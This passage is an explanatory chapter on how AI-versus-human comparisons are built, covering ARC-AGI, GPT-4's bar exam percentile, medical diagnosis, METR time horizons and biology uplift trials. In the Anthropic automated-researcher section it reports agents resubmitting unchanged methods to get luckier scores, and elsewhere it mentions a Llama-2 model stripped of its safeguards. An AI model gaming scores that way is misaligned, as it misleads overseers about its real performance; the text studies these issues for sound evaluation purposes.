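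Both entries come from the testing programme that Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI-2*. They brought 407 people to a conference room for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task completed correctly. On average, nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize. A task stayed in the pool only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. Most tasks had a single test grid, so solving part of a task usually meant solving all of it.

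The 100% is therefore a consequence of how ARC Prize chose the tasks. It threw out those that fewer than two people could solve, and what remained was "100% solvable" by construction. If nine people try a task and each independently has a probability $p$ of solving it, the probability that the task survives is

$$P(\text{survives}) = 1 - (1-p)^9 - 9p(1-p)^8$$

For a task that 60% of people can solve, this comes to 99.6%. For a task that 20% can solve, it is still 56%. A benchmark full of tasks like the second could be entirely "human-solvable" even if most people would fail most of it and no one had solved every task. On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, two people worked through the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, so those figures are scores that individuals achieved.

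The 100% figure is still useful because it shows that people can solve the puzzles, which rules out many broken or impossible items. But it isn't comparable to an AI system's score on a single run. An equivalent test would run the system nine times and give it credit for every task it solved at least twice.

The average human score depends on which tasks are included and how attempts are weighted. People solved 62% of the test grids across all attempts at all candidate tasks, including many that ARC Prize later dropped. For the tasks that were kept, Chollet and colleagues report 66% if every attempt counts equally and 75% if they calculate a success rate for each task and then average those rates.

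All of these figures also reflect the incentives. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved puzzle, so they could earn more by skipping a hard puzzle than by struggling with it. Any look at a puzzle lasting more than five seconds counted as an attempt, and the median attempt took 2.3 minutes. The same people might have scored much higher with an hour for each puzzle and a bonus for accuracy.

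ARC Prize kept the two-person rule for ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions. The central claim of *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 458 participants, is again that people can solve 100% of the games. But its results for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 plays, or 42%. In one game, 2 of 14 players finished.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many actions a player takes, so ARC Prize had to pick a reference player. It first used the second-best person on each level, then switched to the median because one lucky early choice in a game could set a standard that no amount of good play would reach. The median probably covers only people who finished the level, since the others presumably have no action count for it.

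### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In an older case, the system's ranking against people changed only because the reference group did, while its score stayed the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where that percentile came from.

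OpenAI's report cited no source for GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The closest match Martínez found was a chart for the February exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeaters score much lower than first-time takers. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took it in Illinois were repeating it. Martínez then compared GPT-4's score with those of three other groups.

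| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | About 90th percentile | – | – |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

(For the bottom-left figure, Martínez gives 48th in his text and 45th in his own table.)

The last drop is simple arithmetic. GPT-4 scored above the pass mark, so everyone who failed had scored below it, and leaving them out removes only people it had beaten. If a share $c$ of first-time test-takers fail, a model at the 62nd percentile among all of them falls to

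$$\frac{0.62 - c}{1 - c}$$

among those who pass. A failure rate of 27% would take it from the 62nd percentile to the 48th.

Which of these groups is the right one depends on the claim. OpenAI needed only the pass mark to show that GPT-4 could pass the exam. Comparing GPT-4 with lawyers requires a group of people who passed, and it also assumes that the exam resembles a lawyer's work, which Martínez doubts. The February group is hard to justify except for claims about people who sit the exam in February.

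His estimates also have weaknesses, because he had no official score distribution for first-time test-takers and assumed that their scores follow a normal curve. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result but questioned the grading of its essays. If that grading was too generous, the true percentiles would be even lower than he estimated.

### Physicians without their books

People sit the bar exam without notes, but Martínez points out that GPT-4 in effect took an open-book exam, because it had absorbed so much text in training. A Microsoft study of medical diagnosis raises the same problem, with much higher stakes.

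*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name the disease. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers. If the published case doesn't mention a requested test, this model makes up a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would have revealed that the test didn't lead toward the diagnosis.

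Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single model play five doctors with different jobs, such as challenging the leading diagnosis or vetoing expensive tests. The human physicians came from the US and the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience.

| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
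| MAI-DxO set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's main claim was that MAI-DxO is four times as accurate as the physicians, but o3 alone accounted for almost all of that advantage. The five simulated doctors added 1.3 points of accuracy in the cheaper setting and mainly helped by cutting the cost of testing by more than two thirds.

According to Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), the physicians were not allowed to consult colleagues, textbooks or generative AI, all of which they might use in normal practice. Microsoft said this restriction allowed a fair comparison with raw human performance.

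That reason is sound if the question is how much diagnostic skill a person has unaided, but not if the claim is about medical care, because a generalist who meets a baffling case reads about it or calls a specialist. The ban also handicaps a family doctor much more than a model trained on a large part of the medical literature, even though the prompt for the models offered no search tool either.

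Search engines probably also posed a practical problem, because the journal publishes these cases with their answers and a physician might have looked up the case instead of diagnosing it. Giving physicians a medical library with the test cases removed, or letting each consult one colleague, would have avoided this. Nobody knows what they would have scored under those conditions. It could be 30% or 60%, and a score of 60% would have made the headline very different.

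The choice of physicians matters too. The journal's cases cover all of medicine, including rarities such as low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormone-producing tumour. Generalists are a sensible comparison group if the claim is about what a patient's first doctor would work out alone. Specialists working on cases in their own fields, such as cardiologists on the heart cases, would be much harder to beat.

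Biased grading is a less convincing explanation for the gap. o3 graded the diagnoses, including those from MAI-DxO, a system built on o3. But in-house physicians independently re-graded 56 diagnoses from MAI-DxO and 56 from people. They disagreed with o3 on only five of the 112, and in four of those they thought o3 had been too strict.

### Practice for the people and none for the model

The conditions can favour people instead. Linguists have long used nested sentences to test whether a speaker or a program keeps track of grammar. In "The key that the guards near the door carry is old", the verb "is" has to agree with "key", although "guards" is closer. Researchers reported that people handled the harder versions more reliably than language models did.

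Andrew Lampinen, in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), noticed that people and language models had been tested differently. The people had received instructions and a good deal of training on the task, while the models had received only the sentences. When he gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, which was still far less than the people had received, they outperformed the human results, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

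The original comparison tested trained people against an unprepared model. Training people is fair, because a person who doesn't understand the task will fail for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar. The same is true of a model, so both should get enough examples to understand the task.

ARC Prize tried to compare people and models on equal terms in ARC-AGI-3 by giving both the same opening text, the same list of available actions, and one attempt at each unfamiliar game. It says that neither side had an informational advantage. However, the same instructions don't make people and models equally prepared, because most adults have played games before and models have been trained on descriptions of thousands of them.

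### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI agents can do on their own, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, rather than using people's results as a target for agents to beat. It then finds the difficulty at which an agent starts to fail, which it calls the agent's *time horizon*. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

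Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. Each model attempts each task around eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $b$ sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and $H$ is the horizon, the human completion time at which the model succeeds on 50% of tasks. If $b$ is 1, the model succeeds on 73% of tasks that take people half the horizon and on 27% of tasks that take them twice the horizon.

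A five-hour horizon means that the agent completes half of the tasks that take people five hours, so it doesn't imply that the agent is as reliable as a person. It also doesn't measure how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The choice of people affects this scale as much as it affects an ordinary score. The people METR uses are skilled professionals in fields such as software engineering and machine learning, but they start each task without having worked on that project before. Someone who had maintained the code for years would probably finish sooner. The same agent would have a shorter horizon if it were measured in that person's hours.

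#### When the times are estimates

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, with 31 expected to take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of those 31, and the other 26 times are estimates. In the older set, it had measured 6 of the 14.

Paying three professionals $100 an hour to spend 12 hours each on every one of those 26 tasks would cost about $94,000, and some of them would give up. Even when times are measured, averaging only the successful attempts leaves out the slowest people and makes the task look shorter than it would be for a typical professional.

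Estimates of how long tasks take people may be consistently too high or too low, which can distort the trend in time horizons. If every task labelled 16 hours would really take a person 8, agents that solve some of these tasks are assigned horizons that are too long. Weaker agents fail all the long tasks under either label, so their horizons hardly change. The error therefore mainly affects the newest models and makes progress look faster than it was.

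The January figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. METR estimated the horizon of an early GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the release, at 320 minutes, a rise of 6.5 doublings. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were half as long, there would have been 5.5 doublings over the same period, each taking 18% longer. So even a twofold error at the top would leave most of the trend intact. The error would matter far more to someone who wants to know whether Opus 4.5 can do an afternoon's work or a full day's.

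The estimates may also be right on average but scattered, with some easy tasks labelled as long and some hard ones as short. This makes the fitted curve less steep than the true one. The 50% point may stay roughly where it was, but the point at which the model succeeds 80% of the time will move towards shorter tasks, making the model look less dependable than it is.

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon is wide, at 170 to 729 minutes, and the true uncertainty is larger. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the runs, which shows how much the result depends on which tasks were included. But if the estimates of how long people take on the long tasks were all too high, every resample would contain the same error, and the interval would not reflect it.

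METR's horizon estimates changed when it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the human times for 26 of those it kept. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and it thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. As models improve, their horizons will depend more on long tasks, which have the least data on human times.

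### Automated researchers and 28 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison in which an AI system easily outperformed people, along with reasons to interpret the result cautiously. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training the small model for about half an hour and checking the score.

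For comparison, Anthropic recruited 28 researchers who had each written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours and had worked on AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average). It paid them $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. Anthropic's team then implemented each idea, trained the small model with three seeds and scored the results.

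A method's score on one benchmark is its improvement over the untrained model divided by the largest improvement possible. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing, with the untrained model's score in place of chance. Anthropic takes the geometric mean of the benchmark scores for each behaviour, so a method gets zero overall unless it improves on every benchmark. It also gets zero if it clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

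The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after searching for 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. This is a severe handicap under the scoring rule. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen one failed run might have fixed the problem in an hour, as the agents could.

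They also point out that the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it in the same way as picking the best of 50 agent designs after a noisy trial. In 26 cases, Chen and colleagues found an agent resubmitting an unchanged method, apparently to get a luckier score, and they excluded those attempts. The people had between one and seven ideas per behaviour, so chance could raise their best score much less.

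Comparisons with people also depend on whether they use the average or the best result. In Anthropic's public summary, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. The 20% is probably an average over the human ideas, since the paper's opening chart compares the average human idea with the average of the best AI ideas. A later graph shows that the best acceptable human idea on deception closed at least 51%. The AI still did better, closing 82% in the paper's main run, but by a much smaller margin than in the summary.

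Giving both sides the same amount of money wouldn't help the humans. Five agents running for 6.4 hours cost about $128 at Anthropic's figure of $4 an hour each, while one human idea cost up to $1,200, although the $4 excludes the processors used to train the models. Chen and colleagues add that their 28 participants may not represent the strongest researchers, who might also do better with the time and resources of a leading laboratory. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. Testing whether such a team does better than people alone requires an uplift study with a control arm.

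A fairer comparison would let the researchers run experiments too, on the same processors and for the same number of attempts. An easier one would compare the researchers' ideas with the agents' first ideas, proposed before the agents had any feedback. The agents needed 9.7 hours to beat the best human idea on deception and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), so their first ideas were evidently worse than the best human one. That comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because the best human idea was the best of six or seven. Anthropic scored every method in the order the agents proposed them, so it could compare the average first AI idea with the average human idea without running anything new.

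## Measuring what AI adds to what people can already do

To find out whether Anthropic's agents help researchers, someone would have to give the agents to some researchers and not to others. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' results:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{average result with AI} - \text{average result with ordinary resources}$$

The measure of what AI adds to people's performance doesn't include the AI system's own score. Even a model that scores well by itself adds little if people ask it the wrong questions, can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, or lack the skill to carry out its advice.

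The two groups have to be comparable. If people choose whether to use AI, the most motivated or skilled may choose it, and they might have done better even without it. Random assignment prevents this because it makes the groups equal on average in everything, including qualities nobody measured. In a small trial, one group can still be stronger by chance, and the confidence interval accounts for that.

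The people without AI form the control arm, and the result depends as much on what resources they can use as on who they are. If they had none, the measured benefit of AI would include everything they could have found with a search engine. Researchers therefore usually give both arms internet access, but they have to block the AI-written summaries that search engines now show.

Much of the work on uplift concerns biological misuse. Models do well on biology exams, and researchers want to know whether access to a model would help an untrained person do something dangerous that they couldn't already do with the internet.

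### An exercise without a control arm

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe an early exercise on this question in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Seventeen people posed as terrorists trying to obtain a dangerous virus. They spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama-2-70B, a model anyone could download and modify. One version had its normal safeguards and almost always refused. The other had been modified to ignore them, at a cost of about $200.

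The researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information a person would need. No participant obtained all of it, although one came very close. All but one of the participants said the modified version was much more helpful than the normal one. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give many people the means to acquire such a virus.

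The exercise had no group with only internet access, so it can't show how much of this information the participants would have found without the model. Comparing the two versions of the model doesn't show this either, because that comparison is about safeguards. It also doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards, since each participant used both versions side by side, could also search the web, and let one version's answers shape the next question to the other.

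Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they weren't claiming that models supply information people couldn't get elsewhere, only that models help people understand complex topics and judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. That claim is reasonable, but showing that models make people quicker requires measuring how long they take both with and without a model, and the exercise measured only the time with one.

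Critics on the forum LessWrong pointed out the missing control group. A user called a_g, who claimed to be one of the paper's authors and to be speaking only personally, replied that the team had discussed a search-engine control group beforehand and decided against it, although it would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The user also agreed that, without one, the paper doesn't show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

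a_g still defended the paper's main point, which was about future models, on the grounds that a language model is more like a cheap expert tutor than a search engine. This may well be right. But the exercise adds little support for it, because anyone extrapolating uplift to future models needs to know how much uplift there was to begin with.

A control group would have required just 17 more people for an afternoon, but a group that small could have detected only a large effect. If none of the controls had found all the information, at least five of the 17 people with AI would have had to find it for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard one-sided test.

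Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, describes a trial that included an internet-only group. Teams planned an attack on paper, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models, and experts judged how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

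This was a much better design, but it involved only 36 people, and because they worked in teams, there were even fewer plans to compare. The models also refused some requests, so the result applies only to those models with their safeguards on. A group that knew how to get around the refusals might have gained more.

### Novices in a laboratory

Planning on paper doesn't test the manual skill that laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill directly. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They attempted five tasks that model steps in a sensitive procedure but involve no human pathogens. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence.

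An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and 76 to the control arm. Both arms could use the internet. The AI arm could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the control arm. Participants received safety training and the goal of each task, but no other instructions.

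Several details of the design make the comparison more reliable. All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before they were randomly assigned, so the course can't explain a difference between the arms. The staff who tested the laboratory samples didn't know which arm each came from. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of the core sequence, before the participants started work.

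Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). These figures count everyone assigned to each group, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

Leaving those 25 out can change whether a difference is statistically significant. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of the full AI arm succeeded, against 55% of the control arm, and the difference narrowly missed significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. But people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which arm they were in, so those who stayed in each arm may no longer be comparable. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of getting a significant result by luck.

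### What the null result leaves open

Results of 5.2% and 6.6% do not by themselves prove that AI gave no help. Whether a trial can support that conclusion depends on its *statistical power*, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect existed.

Hong and colleagues planned for a much bigger difference, expecting 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish. About 75 people per arm would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be far harder than their pilot tests had suggested, and when almost everyone fails in both arms, the result depends on a few people.

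The actual arm sizes show how large an effect the trial could have found. Let $p_0$ be the completion rate without AI and $p_1$ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detection with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the difference has to be about 2.49 standard errors:

$$p_1 - p_0 \approx (1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{76} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{77}}$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With $p_0$ at 6.6%, solving for $p_1$ gives about 20%. The trial used a stricter test designed for small counts, which raises the required $p_1$ to about 21%, and a two-sided test would have required about 22%. AI would therefore have had to triple the completion rate for the trial to be likely to detect the effect. With five finishers in the control arm, for example, a significant result required at least 13 in the AI arm.

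The trial could easily have missed smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Their 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

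The trial is more informative about how often novices with AI succeeded at all. Four out of 77 did, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, so their forecast for the AI arm was much too high. The trial shows fairly clearly that these models did not make ordinary novices competent at the whole sequence, but not whether the models improved a novice's small chance of success.

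#### The estimate of 1.4

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more information from the data. The model treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so it pulls each task's estimate towards a shared average. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants. Using this model, they estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect is positive at 85.5%.

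This is weaker evidence than a planned analysis, because the researchers chose the method after they knew that few people had finished. It is also an estimate for a single task, and succeeding at one task isn't the same as completing the sequence.

The results for individual steps were similar. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI arm than in the control arm. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than people without it. So the models probably helped people get started and get further, but did not clearly help them finish. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control arm did, but their requests were correct about as often.

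The control arm was also well equipped. People in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If the control arm had been limited to textbooks, the same models might have shown a larger uplift, because people in the AI arm could still have watched the videos.

### Large gains at a computer

Also in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks to do on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI.

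The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an *odds ratio*, the odds of success in one group divided by the odds in the other. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The laboratory trial reports ratios of success rates, so its results can't be compared directly with 4.16. In that trial's cell culture task, the ratio of success rates was 1.25, while the odds ratio was about 1.8.

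| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | 57 |
| Assignment | Random, one arm throughout | 10 people alternated between conditions, 47 were in one condition at random |
| Work | Handling materials in a laboratory for eight weeks | Answering questions and writing code |
| Success | A sample or measurement that passes a test | A correct answer or working program |
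| Without AI | 6.6% completed the core sequence | About 5% accuracy |
| With AI | 5.2% completed the core sequence | Over 17% accuracy |

Both studies mainly used models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the studies tested different kinds of work. On a written question, a model can produce the answer, and the person only has to recognise it and copy it down. In a laboratory, the person has to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and complete every step of a long procedure.

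Zhang and colleagues collected many answers from each of their ten regular participants. Comparing each person's answers across conditions removes the effect of differences in ability between people, which makes a large effect of AI easier to detect. But ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general, and alternating the conditions in a fixed pattern is weaker than randomising their order.

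The control arm's resources mattered here as well. On one long task, both groups received the scientific paper that contained the key method, and the uplift disappeared. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of AI on such a task would have come from finding the paper. Their explanation is only a guess, because the task had other problems, including a section of the instructions that the researchers accidentally left out.

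#### The models' own scores

The same study shows why a model's own score can't stand in for uplift. Zhang and colleagues also ran models alone on the questions.

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% |

On the molecular biology test, people using AI scored about half as high as AI alone. Many of them probably doubted correct answers or chose the wrong one when models disagreed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, people with AI scored far higher than the average model and higher than the best one, at 21.1%. They could ask follow-up questions and search the web, while the models alone got a single prompt. A few participants also found some of the questions online,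 which makes the comparison less certain. The researchers stopped collecting data on this test early to limit the problem.

Uplift is the difference between how people score with AI and how they score without it, so even a perfect forecast of the score with AI would not be enough to calculate it. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% without AI, and the uplift was 31 points. If they had scored 40% without AI, the uplift would have been about one point with the same models.

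Human experts with internet access scored 31.0% on that test, below the novices with AI. This doesn't show that AI turned the novices into experts, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and a written test covers only part of what an expert's job requires.

### Old models, novices and the cost of waiting

The main models participants used were more than half a year old when Hong and colleagues published their results. The researchers acknowledge that newer tools make fewer mistakes with biological data, and warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. This seriously limits the trial's use in decisions about current models. The trial is still a useful reference point because someone could repeat it with newer models, the same tasks and the same kind of control arm, and see whether the difference has grown.

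Better models may not be enough to change the result. In the computer-based study, models of the same generation often did better on their own than the people using them, so the limit was partly in how people used the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph was an obvious way to ask what was wrong with a sample. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Extra use may not help, or people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Only random assignment to different amounts of training or use could separate these explanations.

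There is also an argument for studying trained people instead of novices. Hong and colleagues point out that trained people can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, while a novice may do neither. If so, a new model could become useful to people with some training well before it helps beginners, and a trial of novices would give a late warning. But there are far more novices than trained biologists, so even a small improvement in novices' chances of success could matter. I think both groups are worth testing, since neither group's result predicts the other's.

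Trained people are harder to compare because their experience varies more. An evaluator could have each person do one task with AI and a similar one without it, then compare that person's two results. Half of them should start with AI so that practice doesn't favour one condition. This design only works if the two tasks are equally difficult and the first doesn't teach people how to do the second. Since many experts would succeed with or without AI, the time they take may be a more useful measure than their success rate.

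In the forum discussion *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, one commenter agreed that a control group is vital for good science but argued that the 2023 exercise still justified temporary regulation while researchers developed better tests. The commenter was more troubled that the paper did not list the missing control group as a limitation. Another commenter pointed out that AI could increase risk even when the information is already public, because small inconveniences stop people from doing things.

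Waiting for evidence is risky when the possible harm is severe. A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, and people can't take back a model's weights once others have downloaded them. A government can reasonably take precautions before anyone has measured uplift, but it should defend them as precautions, with an explicit judgement about the probability and size of the harm. The 2023 exercise had no control group, so it couldn't have provided evidence of a measured increase in risk. Adding one would have delayed the paper very little.

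### Developers who felt faster

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for a control arm. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. The developers predicted that AI would speed them up and afterwards estimated that it had, but they took longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

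Randomising tasks instead of people suits a small group because each developer works under both conditions. Randomising people would have put eight developers in each arm, and one unusually fast person could have distorted the result.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%.

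The result applies to experienced programmers working in familiar code with early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. AI might have sped up a beginner or somebody new to the project. The gap between what participants believed and what was measured is a more general warning, because participants' opinions are often the easiest evidence to collect. The participants who found the modified Llama model more helpful in 2023 were also giving an opinion. Over the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI came to think it was helping them less.

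In February 2026, METR reported that its follow-up data suggested AI made developers faster, but that it considered the estimates unreliable. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If those were the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the follow-up would have underestimated the benefit. METR decided to change the experiment's design.

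## Checking someone else's claim

A reviewer usually reads a paper after the experiments are over. They can't redesign the study, but they can check whether the comparisons in it support the conclusion:

1. Restate the claim as a difference between two scores.
2. Name the rival explanation that would do the most damage to it.
3. Find the comparison that rules out that explanation.
4. Check that both sides of the comparison had the same resources and care.
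5. Check whether chance could have produced the difference.
6. Ask for a new experiment or for narrower wording.

Journalists and buyers can follow the same steps. They can't demand an experiment, but they can narrow the wording when they repeat the claim.

### An invented abstract

Suppose a reviewer receives a paper with this abstract:

> Contracts are hard for AI because related clauses are often far apart. We present Clausewise, an agent that writes a plan before it reads. On 150 questions about contracts, Clausewise answered 66% correctly, compared with 54% for the best earlier agent and 61% for lawyers. Planning gives AI expert-level legal reasoning.

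The last sentence claims that planning causes the gain, that the agent matches experts, and that both are true of AI and legal reasoning in general. Each claim needs its own comparison, as in the table of five kinds of claim. The reviewer should start with the claim that matters most to whether the paper is worth publishing, which here is the one about planning. It can be restated as "Clausewise answers more of these 150 questions with its planning step than without it." The abstract doesn't give a score for Clausewise without planning, so neither the 54% nor the 61% tests this claim.

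The methods section suggests several rival explanations. Clausewise runs on a newer model, Model B, while the earlier agent ran on Model A. Clausewise also answers each question five times and takes a majority vote. Some of the contracts are public, so Model B may have been trained on them. But that would probably help Clausewise with or without planning, so it would weaken the comparison with lawyers much more than the claim about planning. The newer model is the most serious rival explanation, because only Clausewise used it and it could easily account for 12 points.

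To rule it out, the reviewer needs a score for Clausewise on Model B with the planning step removed. They should check the appendix before asking for one, since researchers often put ablations there. Suppose this version scores 60% in an appendix table. Clausewise then keeps half of its 12-point lead over the earlier agent without planning, so planning can account for at most the other 6 points.

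The same table lists the cost per question as $0.90 with planning and $0.40 without. The agent that plans also reads more of each contract, which might explain the 6-point difference. A fairer control would spend the $0.50 difference in cost on more votes. The reviewer should also check whether the prompt for the run without planning still tells the agent to follow a plan.

The lawyers' score has problems too, because it comes from five junior lawyers who had ten minutes per contract and couldn't search the text. The checklist from Wei, Paskov and colleagues covers details like these, which make the phrase "expert-level" unjustified here.

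The next check is whether chance could explain the difference between 99 correct answers with planning and 90 without it. Suppose the developers released the individual answers, which show 24 questions that only the version with planning got right and 15 that only the version without it got right. The sign test gives a p-value of about 0.20, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of planning runs from 2 points worse to 14 points better. With only the two scores, a reviewer would have to treat the runs as independent, which widens the interval to between 5 points worse and 17 points better.

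Running the fairer control on all 150 questions would cost $135. That is cheap, but it probably wouldn't settle anything, because 150 questions are too few to detect a 6-point effect reliably. Let $q$ be the share of questions that exactly one version gets right and $d$ the true difference. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions has to be about

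$$n \approx \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2\, q}{d^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.26}{0.06^2} \approx 567$$

The developers would have to add about 420 questions. If a lawyer needs an hour to write and check each one, that is more than ten weeks of full-time work. The reviewer can therefore offer a choice. To keep the claim that planning causes the gain, the developers need both the fairer control and the extra questions. Otherwise they can replace the last sentence of the abstract with what they found:

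> An agent built on Model B answered 66% of 150 questions about contracts correctly with a planning step and 60% without it. The planning step more than doubled the cost per question, and the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

### How often missing ablations get noticed

The third step depends on a reviewer noticing that a comparison is missing. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests how well language models do this, with one task from an author's point of view and one from a reviewer's. The reviewer's task uses papers from ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews.

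| | Proposing ablations | Finding missing ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 83, from 14 conferences | 350 ICLR submissions, 2023 to 2025 |
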